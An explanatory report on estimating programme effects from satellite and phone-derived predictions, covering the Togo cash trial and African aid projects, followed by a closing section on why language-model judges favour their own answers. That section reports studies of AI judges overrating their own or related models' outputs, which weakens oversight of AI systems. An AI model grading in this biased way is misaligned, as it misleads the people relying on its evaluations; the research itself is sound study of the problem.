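Of the 66 paid villages with metal roofs, 63 (95%) are out of poverty, but the model still predicts 90%. Of the 34 without metal roofs, 7 (21%) are out of poverty, and the model predicts 10%. Both predictions are too low for the paid villages, so the estimated effect is 12.8 points instead of 20. This estimate misses more than a third of the effect, even though the image identifies a village's status correctly nine times in ten.

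Shrinkage also explains the gap between 12.8 and 20. Their ratio is 0.64, which equals the R² of the prediction. If the images carried no information about poverty, the model would predict the same value for every village. The estimated effect would then be zero with a very small standard error, even though the images provide no evidence about whether the programme worked.

Rambachan and colleagues show formally that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate can be too high or too low. They also state that the practice can reverse the sign of an effect, which is a stronger claim than their formal result supports. Shrinkage alone produces errors in both directions, because it makes a beneficial programme look less beneficial and a harmful one less harmful. If the outcome has only two values, the programme affects the image only through the outcome, and there are no other variables to adjust for,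 then the estimate is the true effect multiplied by R², which cannot be negative, so the sign cannot reverse.

With more than two levels of wealth, the estimated effect of a programme can have the wrong sign. For example, poor villages with a wealth index of 20 might have thatched roofs, middling ones at 40 metal roofs, and rich ones at 60 tiles that look like thatch from above. If four fifths of the villages that seem to have thatch are poor and one fifth are rich, the model predicts 28 for all of them. A programme that lifts a village from 40 to 60, and so from metal to tiles, lowers its predicted wealth from 40 to 28. The estimated effect is then a loss of 12 points, although the village actually gained 20.

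Rambachan and colleagues also examined a field experiment by Jack and colleagues, who offered farmers payments for not burning crop residue. A classifier labelled each field as burned or unburned from satellite data. According to those labels, the offer raised the share of unburned fields by 7.9 percentage points. Surveyors also checked randomly chosen fields in person, and among these the classifier labelled unburned fields as unburned 53 percentage points more often than it did burned fields. Dividing 7.9 by 0.53 gives an effect of about 15 points, nearly twice as large. The standard error also doubles, to 8.4 points, so the estimate is imprecise.

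Rambachan and colleagues surveyed leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 and found this practice in about half of the papers that used remotely sensed outcomes. The other half used similar reasoning without an explicit formula. The practice is valid if the programme affects the outcome only by changing what the image shows. That is more plausible for some crops or irrigation works than for household wealth.

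### Errors that differ between town and country

A single slope for a whole country can also be misleading. Suppose half of a country's villages are rural, with an average wealth of 40, and half are urban, with an average of 60, and the standard deviation within each half is 10. A map that only distinguishes rural from urban villages, predicting 40 for the first and 60 for the second, explains half of the national variation in wealth and has a slope of 0.5 across the country. But if a programme adds 5 points to rural wealth without making villages look like towns, the map shows no effect. If another programme builds a market and a paved square, the map could show a gain of 20 points.

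Real maps have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In the ten countries that Aiken and colleagues studied, average rank correlations between predicted and measured wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone, and from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone. Someone evaluating a rural programme therefore cannot rely on accuracy figures for the whole country.

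The maps tend to overstate rural wealth and understate urban wealth. If an evaluator compares villages that received a programme with towns that did not, these errors become part of δ. Comparing changes over time removes them only if each group's error stays the same, which is doubtful where villages are growing into towns.

The maps ranked rural areas too high in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and too low in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, so an agency cannot assume that a correction suited to one country will suit another. Where a map overstates the wealth of poor rural villages, an agency using it can exclude them from aid, and a later assessment using the same map can again make them appear not to need it.

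Night lights, a widely used proxy for economic activity, are a more extreme case. Huber and Mayoral (2024), in *Economic Development in Pixels*, report that 89% of the 10 km map cells in Tanzania were dark in 2013 and that about 54% of Tanzanians lived in them. A programme could substantially raise consumption there without producing any light that a satellite detects.

Huber and Mayoral also repeated two well-known studies that used night lights to measure development in Africa. One had found that places with centralised ethnic institutions were more developed, and the other that national institutions had no effect. Both conclusions reversed when Huber and Mayoral replaced night lights with consumption estimates that they had corrected for shrinkage. They argue that the errors in night lights were related to the institutions. But their consumption estimates come from a model that uses night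 lights as one of its inputs, so the reversal shows that the conclusions depend on the measure, but not which conclusions are right.

### Intervals that miss the measured value

Proctor and colleagues tested how often ordinary confidence intervals allow for such errors. They used data on 40,000 1-km squares of land in the United States, with both direct measurements and satellite predictions of six variables, including income, forest cover and road length. (For forest cover and night lights, the direct measurements were themselves more accurate satellite data.) They added temperature and rainfall, ran 42 regressions of one variable on another, and checked whether each gave the same answer when the predicted outcome replaced the measured one.

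The 95% intervals from predictions contained the estimate from direct measurements less than 25% of the time on average. The median error in the estimate was 10%, but the mean was 37% because a few pairs had very large errors. The standard errors were also typically about 12% too small. Estimates from predictions had the right sign 99% of the time, so they were much more reliable about the direction of a relationship than about its size.

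Most of the variation in bias between pairs came from errors in one variable that were related to the level of the other, the source of δ in the formula above. Shrinkage explained little of it. These regressions compared places without randomisation, and a randomised programme that did not change the image itself would avoid most of this error. An agency that chooses villages with one map and measures them with a related map would still face it. The samples were also very large, which made the intervals so narrow that even a small bias could make them miss the true value. In a trial with a few hundred villages, wider intervals would include the true value more often, although the estimates would be just as biased.

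The same failure appears in a study of an actual policy. Deschenes, Greenstone and Shapiro used pollution monitors to estimate that a US programme to cut nitrogen oxide emissions had lowered fine-particle pollution by 1.03 micrograms per cubic metre. When Proctor and colleagues repeated the analysis with satellite-based pollution estimates, they estimated a reduction of 0.52, with a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.86, which excludes the monitor-based estimate.

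## Aid chosen by prediction and evaluated by prediction

In 2020 Togo's government used predictions from satellite images and phone records to choose who would receive emergency cash. Researchers then tested whether they could also use phone records to measure the effects of the cash. They also interviewed participants, so their trial shows how far predicted effects can differ from independently measured ones.

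### How Togo chose recipients

The programme, called Novissi, began in and around the capital and later expanded to rural areas with the charity GiveDirectly. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a case study from a network of development economists, describes how the rural expansion chose people. Researchers trained a model on survey data and satellite images to estimate wealth in areas of about 2.4 square kilometres. The government used these estimates to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (small administrative districts). A second model predicted mobile subscribers' consumption from their phone records. Subscribers with predicted consumption below $1.25 a day, the poorest 29%, were eligible for cash.

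GiveDirectly has since adapted the approach for other countries. A 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, reached 12,800 households and delivered aid in three and a half months instead of nine. A programme that chooses people this way already has access to their phone records, so estimating its effects from the same records would cost little.

### The trial

*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such estimates would be correct. The trial covered the 49,083 eligible people who registered in the first three months. A lottery gave 27,673 of them five monthly payments of $15.50 for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021 and did not know beforehand that they would.

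In May 2021, before anyone in the second group had received money, interviewers from Togo's statistics institute called 24,294 of the participants' phone numbers and completed 9,511 usable interviews. The interviewers did not know who had been given cash, but the respondents did, which could have affected how they described their lives. There is no obvious reason, though, why such errors would correlate with the errors in their phone-based scores.

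The interviews showed that the cash improved food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072. These gains are small, since an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People's view of their own economic status rose by 0.040, although the evidence for this was weaker. The programme had no detectable effect on consumption as estimated by the proxy means test, the measure that the targeting model had learned to predict. The test uses household facts that mostly reflect long-term poverty, which a few payments of about $14 would hardly change.

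### Outcome models related to the targeting model

The researchers estimated the outcomes from phone data in two ways. The first was to train models on a survey from September 2020, before the programme, and apply them to phone records from the programme months. For the proxy means test, this repeated the procedure that had selected the recipients, but with newer phone records. For food security and the other outcomes, they trained separate models on other answers from the same survey. The second method was to train new models on the May 2021 interviews.

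The outcome models used 824 measures of how people called, texted and moved around, drawn from the same kind of phone records that the targeting model used. Some were also trained on the same survey, but none simply repeated the score used to select people for aid.

The researchers left out mobile money records because the programme paid people through mobile money. With those records, a model comparing one paid and one unpaid person identified the paid one 99.8% of the time. Without them, it succeeded about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A welfare model that used mobile money records could have counted the payment itself as an improvement in welfare.

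The lottery was among people the targeting model had already selected, so if the outcome models repeated any of the targeting model's errors, those errors would largely cancel between the paid and unpaid groups.

These errors would not cancel in an estimate of how poor the participants were. Everyone in the trial had a predicted consumption below $1.25 a day when the programme selected them. The model trained before the programme later predicted an average of $1.41 for the unpaid group, using phone records from the trial months. If the two sets of predictions are on the same scale, an agency comparing them would have reported a rise of at least 16 cents a day among people who had received nothing. The group's average was $1.31 in interviews, so the later predictions were too high, though regression to the mean probably also explains part of the apparent rise.

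### What the phone records showed

Effects estimated only from predicted outcomes were generally not statistically significant. The table compares the interview-based estimates with the phone-based estimates from models trained after the programme. Effects are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Effect in interviews | Variation the phone model explained | Phone-based effect |
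|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 (0.022) | 0.8% | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 (0.019) | 0.2% | 0.030 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 (0.022) | 0.8% | 0.001 |
| Access to health care | 0.010 (0.023) | 0.7% | 0.031 |
| Seven outcomes combined | 0.061 (0.023) | 2.6% | 0.015 |

The phone-based figures for mental health and health care come from J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary of the published article. The other figures come from an earlier draft of that article, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*. The draft gave 0.028 and 0.021 for the phone-based mental health and health care effects.

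The models trained before the programme did no better. They estimated an effect of −0.003 on food security and −0.013 on perceived economic status, neither significant. Their only significant result was for the proxy means test, where they estimated that the cash had made people poorer by 0.7 cents a day. The estimate from the interviews was a gain of 0.2 cents a day, with a standard error of 1.2 cents.

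The models' low accuracy is enough to explain why the phone-based estimate did not detect an effect on food security. A calibrated model picks up only a fraction of an effect, and that fraction equals its R², so a model with an R² of 0.8% would show a gain of 0.064 as 0.0005. Rescaling the predictions to vary as much as the survey index would raise this to about 0.006, which is less than half the standard error of the phone-based estimate (0.013). By the same reasoning, phone records for the 48,759 participants in the analysis contain about as much information on food security as 390 interviews, while the researchers had more than 9,000 interviews.

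The larger phone-based estimates for mental health and health care are not evidence that the method worked for those outcomes. Both could be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level in the draft. If cash affected phone use only by improving mental health, a model this inaccurate should have produced an estimate of about 0.003 for mental health, a tenth of the published figure. The interviews found no significant change in access to health care.

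They could also reflect a direct effect of the cash on phone use. *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) reports that the payments significantly changed 35% of the 824 measures. For example, recipients used their phones on more days and made more calls. If healthier people generally call more, a model will predict better health for anyone who spends a cash grant on calls.

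The published article also reports that combining the predictions with outcomes surveyed after the programme gave estimated effects similar to those from the survey.

### How targeting uses up the predictor's information

Aiken and colleagues suggest that the participants were too similar for the phone models to tell apart. All were registered to vote in the poorest cantons and had low predicted consumption.

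Suppose that phone records show only whether someone is a heavy or a light user, and that half of all subscribers are in each group. Heavy users consume $2 a day on average and light users $1, with a standard deviation of $0.50 within each group. The variance is then 0.25 between the groups and 0.25 within them, so the records explain half of the variation in consumption. If a programme admits only light users, their consumption still varies with a standard deviation of $0.50, but the records explain none of that variation because everyone admitted has the same prediction of $1. Training a new model on this group would not help, because the programme has already used all the information in the records to select its members.

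Real scores take many values, so selection leaves some of their variation. Let v be the share of the scores' variance that remains in the selected group. If people's consumption varies equally around high and low predictions, then

$$R^2_{\text{selected}} = \frac{v\,R^2}{v\,R^2 + 1 - R^2}$$

Selecting the lowest 29% of a normal distribution gives v = 0.26. In the September 2020 survey, which covered subscribers in the poorest cantons regardless of their predicted consumption, the phone model explained 14.3% of the variation in the proxy means test. For the people selected, the formula gives a lower figure of 4.2%, and the trial found 4.9%.

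The close match is partly luck. Selection on the scores alone should have reduced the standard deviation of consumption only from $0.74 to $0.70, but in the trial it was $0.49, so something else also made the participants more alike. Consumption may vary less, in dollars, among poorer people.

Choosing the cantons had probably already removed some of the variation. A model trained on a national survey in Togo had a correlation of 0.46 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.38 in the poorest cantons and 0.25 in the trial. The national survey was done in person, which may account for some of the difference. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when predicting household assets in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. Correlations were 0.44 to 0.60 in the national samples but 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people only.

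Good targeting therefore makes the same data less useful for evaluation, even if the two models share no errors. An accuracy figure measured before selection, such as the 14.3% in Togo, overstates how well a model will distinguish between the people a programme serves.

### Why hunger was harder to predict than poverty

The similarity of the participants is not the full explanation. In the September 2020 survey, before selection on phone scores, the phone model explained 14.3% of the variation in the proxy means test but only 0.2% of the variation in food security.

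One possible reason is that phone use depends more on lasting wealth than on recent hardship. Someone who can afford a smartphone will use more mobile data for years, but may not change their calling habits in a month when food is short. Aiken and colleagues found support for this in their four-country comparison, which also included Afghanistan and Malawi. Correlations between predicted and surveyed values ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security.

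Location may matter too. The targeting model relied heavily on location information from phone records, such as which towers a person's calls pass through. This helps if poverty is concentrated in certain places. In Togo, by the researchers' measure, the proxy means test varied 8 to 15 times as much between cantons as within them. For food security and the other outcomes, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.1, so where someone lived was much less useful for predicting them.

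Survey answers about hunger may also be noisy. The researchers doubt that this was the main problem, because the interviews were precise enough to detect the programme's effects. That argument is not conclusive, since an average over thousands of interviews can reveal a small effect even if each answer is very noisy, and noise makes individual answers harder for any model to predict. Their other test is more informative. They used the model to predict who had received cash, which they knew without error, and it did little better than chance. Noisy answers cannot explain that failure, which suggests that the payments changed phone use too little for the model to identify recipients.

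### Drift and small effects

The relationship between phone use and poverty also changed over time, a problem known as model drift. The model trained before the programme explained 3.0% of the variation in the proxy means test in May 2021, compared with 4.9% for the model trained on the new interviews. An agency that reuses its targeting model without collecting new survey data would lose accuracy from drift as well as from selection.

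Finally, the effects were small. Aiken and colleagues suggest that phone data may work better for programmes with larger effects, and they cite a Kenyan programme whose much larger transfers raised food security by 0.26 standard deviations. But in Togo, a larger effect would not have been enough without a more accurate model. With a model that explains 0.8% of the variation, a gain of 0.26 would appear as about 0.023 after rescaling, less than twice the standard error. In early results from a cash programme in Haiti, phone-based estimates of food security were also too noisy to detect an effect.

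### Satellite images on both sides of an aid study

The Togo researchers could compare their predictions with interviews, but many aid projects have no suitable survey. In *Chinese vs. World Bank development projects*, Daoud, Conlin and Jerzak (2026) studied 9,899 neighbourhoods in 36 African countries to estimate how projects begun between 2002 and 2013 affected local wealth. They used satellite images to estimate both where projects were likely to go and how wealthy each neighbourhood became. They did this after the funders had chosen the sites, so their model played no part in that choice.

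They measured wealth with the same satellite map of the International Wealth Index that Antar and colleagues used, because household surveys rarely return to the same place. In one neighbourhood, for example, surveyors had recorded an index of 19.6 for 2005–2007 but nothing for the study's three other periods. The map provided estimates of 15.1, 20.3 and 21.0 for those periods.

Funders do not choose sites at random, so in a simple comparison, existing wealth could look like the effect of a project. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability that each neighbourhood would receive a project, using daytime satellite images from before the project and data such as population density, conflict deaths and the birthplaces of national leaders. They then gave more weight to neighbourhoods where the prediction was further from what happened. For instance,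 a neighbourhood that received a project despite a predicted probability of 20% counts five times, because it represents similar places that mostly received none. If the probabilities are accurate, the weighted groups with and without projects should look alike in the earlier images.

The estimated effects on the 100-point wealth index varied widely by sector. For Chinese projects, the median estimate across methods ranged from 1.2 points for agriculture to 15.2 for emergency response. For World Bank projects, it ranged from −0.2 points for government and civil society to 12.3 for trade and tourism. Methods that included satellite images gave estimates about 2.8 points smaller on average than otherwise similar methods.

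Daoud and colleagues interpret this reduction as bias being removed. Officials consult maps when they choose sites, and satellite images show much of the same information, including terrain, roads and buildings. If officials favour places that were already better off, adjusting for the images should bring the estimates closer to the true effects. The researchers conclude that earlier studies that did not use images probably overstated the benefits of aid.

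A different explanation is also possible, because the outcome comes from satellite images. Suppose that projects tend to go to places with paved roads, and that the map overstates wealth by 4 points wherever it detects them. Suppose also that places with and without projects are equally wealthy and that the projects have no effect. A simple comparison would still give an effect of up to 4 points. Adjusting for earlier images would reduce it to zero by comparing places with similar roads. The adjustment would be removing an error in the map, though it could be mistaken for removing a real difference in wealth. A study that measured wealth with household surveys would not have had that error, so we could not tell from the reduction whether such a study had overstated the benefits.

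Adjusting for the images could also hide part of a real effect. Some neighbourhoods received projects in more than one period, so an image taken before one project may already show a road built by an earlier one. Adjusting for that image would then remove some of the earlier project's contribution to wealth. Both possibilities are inferences from the study's design, and its results do not show how large either effect is.

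### Dropping night lights and comparing places with themselves

Daoud and colleagues did examine one form of reuse. Night-time images went into the wealth map, and brightness at night before a project was also a control variable. They therefore repeated the analysis without that control for 25 combinations of funder and sector. The new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.85. The median change was 2.05 index points and the largest was 7.38.

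The correlation suggests that the ranking of the projects was fairly stable, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because it would be exactly 1 even if every estimate had moved by five points in the same direction. A typical change of 2 points matters little for an estimate of 15, but it is larger than the estimated effect of Chinese agricultural projects. The check also uses daytime images both to model where projects went and to measure wealth, so it cannot rule out errors that come from roofs or roads.

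Another check gave much smaller effects. The researchers used fixed effects to compare each neighbourhood with itself in periods with and without a new project. This removes all constant differences between neighbourhoods, including constant errors in the map. The plotted estimates were within about 2 points of zero. Estimates for Chinese projects were still positive, while those for World Bank projects more often changed sign. For World Bank projects in government and civil society, the estimate was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.11.

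Much of the 12- or 15-point effects may therefore come from lasting differences between places that the weighting did not remove. But the smaller estimates could be too low. They depend on the limited number of neighbourhoods whose status changed during the study. The map was also trained mainly on differences between places, so it may capture only part of a change within one place over three years.

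To decide between these explanations, researchers would need household survey data on wealth in neighbourhoods with and without projects, collected after the projects began and not used to train the map. They could then estimate the effects with both surveyed and predicted wealth, each time with and without adjusting for earlier images. If the adjustment reduced both sets of estimates by similar amounts, this would support the view that it removes real differences between sites. If it reduced only the estimates based on predicted wealth, errors in the map would be the better explanation. Surveys of the same neighbourhoods before and after a project would also show how much of a real change in wealth appears in the map.

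### Large transfers and visible housing in Kenya

Satellite-based evaluation gave more encouraging results in rural Kenya, where Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro studied the long-term effects of one-time $1,000 cash transfers. According to Aiken and colleagues' summary, estimates based on housing quality in satellite images were similar to survey estimates but noisier.

The transfers were more than ten times the total each person in Togo received ($65 for men and $77.50 for women). A family can replace a roof or add a building with $1,000. Monthly payments of about $14 are hardly enough for that and are more likely to be spent on food and other daily needs. The longer period also gave families time to build.

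The choice of outcome probably helped as well. A satellite can observe a roof directly, so a model only has to recognise it in the image, whereas in Togo the models had to infer hunger and distress from patterns of calls. And if better housing is itself the outcome of interest, a new roof is part of the effect and belongs in the estimate.

An agency that used the same images to estimate overall wealth would lose this advantage, as in the earlier example of the charity that installs metal roofs.

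## Why a language model favours its own answers

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a language model may favour its own answers when it grades them. The model may make the same mistakes when judging as when writing, overrate text that it finds predictable, or recognise its own writing. Its preferences may also have passed to another model through training data, so that it favours that model's answers too. The cause matters because rewording an answer might stop the model from recognising it but would not correct a mistake that the model makes both when writing and when judging.

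### Shared mistakes

A judge without a reference answer tends to accept any mistake that it would have made itself.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 700 right. Two judges, who would also each get 700 right, grade it by answering every question themselves and accepting the model's answer if it matches theirs. One judge, a sibling of the model, also gets 200 of the model's 300 missed questions wrong, and on 60% of those 200 it picks the same wrong option. The other judge, which is unrelated, gets 30% of the questions wrong whether or not the model did, and when both are wrong it picks the same option a third of the time.

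| | Sibling judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 600 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Reported accuracy | 72% | 52% |

The sibling's total is close to the true 70% only because the wrong answers it accepts nearly offset the right answers it rejects. It accepts 40% of the model's wrong answers, while the unrelated judge accepts 10%. If the sibling also graded an unrelated model that was just as accurate, it would give that model 52%, favouring the related model by 20 points without using any information about which model wrote each answer. A judge that gave exactly the same answers as the model would report an accuracy of 100%.

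If a judge favours its own answers because it shares their mistakes, it should also be lenient towards other models that make similar mistakes, including models from other companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with options and once without. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled the judge's. The judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after controlling for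 accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). However, models that make similar mistakes may also write alike, so similar style could explain part of the effect.

Kim and colleagues removed style as a factor by having one model judge the others, with its own multiple-choice answers as the key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

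Newer measurements confirm that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

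Choosing a judge from another family reduces the overlap less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families assess the same true and false claims. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

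Using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations, one study found that the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, switching to a judge from another family would lower the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping a judge from the same family but halving its error rate would lower the share to 6.3%. In the actual data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With a second kind of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. These models assessed fixed claims, and their errors might overlap more when one grades text that the other wrote.

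The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. It should help if judges repeat their own mistakes, because it gives them another chance to find the right answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that more reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more accurate as judges but did not reduce their self-preference.

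### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted a whole text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here x is the prompt and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the answer. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Since a model writes by picking tokens it gives a high probability, it usually assigns low perplexity to its own text.

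Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that language models used as judges overrate text that is predictable to them (low-perplexity text), whoever wrote it. If so, a judge should prefer the more predictable of two answers more strongly than people do. It should also favour its own text no more than another model's when the two are equally predictable.

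They tested this on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, using six open models as judges. For each judge, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and counted how often the judge chose the first. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judges in most cases chose their own text about as often as other models' text.

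However, the researchers could not test whether familiarity explains the self-preference of GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other one.

In later tests, familiarity explained only part of the bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. With that difference held constant, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English.

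Pombal and colleagues tested self-preference on outputs that a program or a panel of models had found to fail some requirement. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among equally predictable outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, it was 1.48 for programming tasks, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple writing instructions. This suggests that something besides familiarity affects judgments of code. But outputs within that quarter still vary in predictability, and a judge's own could be the more predictable ones.

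### Recognising its own writing

A judge might also recognise its own answer and prefer it for that reason. If so, its preference should grow as it gets better at recognising its own text, and shrink if somebody disguises the text.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested the first prediction in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of unlabelled summaries, with one of its own in each pair. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% expected from guessing.

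The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate. The trained versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, fit the same roughly linear relationship. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training, so the training had not simply made the models write better summaries.

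The researchers caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. The training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, so it may have learned to choose its own summary whatever the question was. Preference could also cause recognition, if a judge attributes an answer to itself because it agrees with it. The same doubt applies to a newer result from Pombal and colleagues, whose ratio on programming tasks was 1.88 for outputs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not.

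Labels provide a cleaner test because the researcher controls what the judge is told about the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten recent models to pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7. Some prompts labelled a selection as the judge's own, and others labelled it as the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher average scores to selections labelled as their own, and the true source had no significant effect.

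A judge model that classifies a text as its own therefore tends to score it higher. This does not show whether judges recognise their own text without being told it is theirs, or how often they do so while grading.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether a model acting as a judge favours its own answer less when that answer is disguised. Models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions and gave a reason for each answer. They then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, the researchers had another model replace two words in it with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise the answer as their own and less likely to prefer it. The swap had a much smaller effect when the altered answer came from another model. People who compared 500 pairs of original and altered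 answers found no difference in quality.

However, the gains do not always match the change in recognition. The rate at which Mistral Small chose the rival's right answer over its own wrong one rose from 26.8% to 33.5% after the swap. Its overall accuracy at recognising its own answers fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%, which seems too small a drop to explain the improvement. Changing two words also makes an answer less predictable to the model that wrote it, so lower familiarity may have contributed.

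Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated this kind of test but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, as a control. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being better than the right ones, only 6.5 points more than it gave the substitutes. Two smaller models showed no extra preference for their own answers. Much of the apparent self-preference in this experiment therefore came from difficulty in judging hard questions. Even the remaining 6.5 points may not come from the judge recognising its own answers, because a substitute could have picked a different wrong option from the judge's.

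### Inherited taste

A student model, which is trained on another model's answers, can inherit that model's style. A judge can therefore overrate a student if the judge or a related model wrote the student's training data. Li and colleagues call this bias preference leakage. They distinguish three cases: the judge and the model that wrote the data are the same model, one is derived from the other, or both belong to the same family.

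In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, and did the same with a Qwen model. They started from versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have given them another model's style. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained models against each other in pairs on two sets of questions.

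If judges favour their own students, a student should win more often when its teacher is the judge. For students i and j, let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when the teacher of j is the judge. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-a_j}{a_j}\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the average of the two win rates that the judges give student i, and $a_j$ is the same for student j. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. Because both judges see the same answers, a real difference in quality between the students does not by itself produce a positive score.

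The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o or Gemini.

| Relationship to the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Derived from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the researchers trained one student on another student's answers, so the judge's preferences had passed through two rounds of training. The third row includes GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, and the fourth includes GPT-3.5 Turbo judging the same student.

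The leakage score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. The researchers ran the relatedness tests only on the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, where leakage was large, so the figures in the table may be higher than typical.

The bias also depended on how the student learned. When the teachers only ranked answers that other models had written, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the researchers only put a few of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, the score was −2.7%. These results suggest that a student acquires most of the relevant traits by learning to reproduce the teacher's text. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing. This pattern fits a difference in taste better than shared factual mistakes.

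A disagreement between two judges does not show which one is wrong, so Li and colleagues also used pairs of answers that people had compared. In each pair, one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points.

Recognition probably does not explain this bias. When the researchers asked the judges which answer in a pair came from their own student, the judges were right 30% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. The students' text therefore carried traces of their teachers, and these traces may have influenced the judges' preferences even though the judges could not identify the students.

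### When names are hidden and style is disguised

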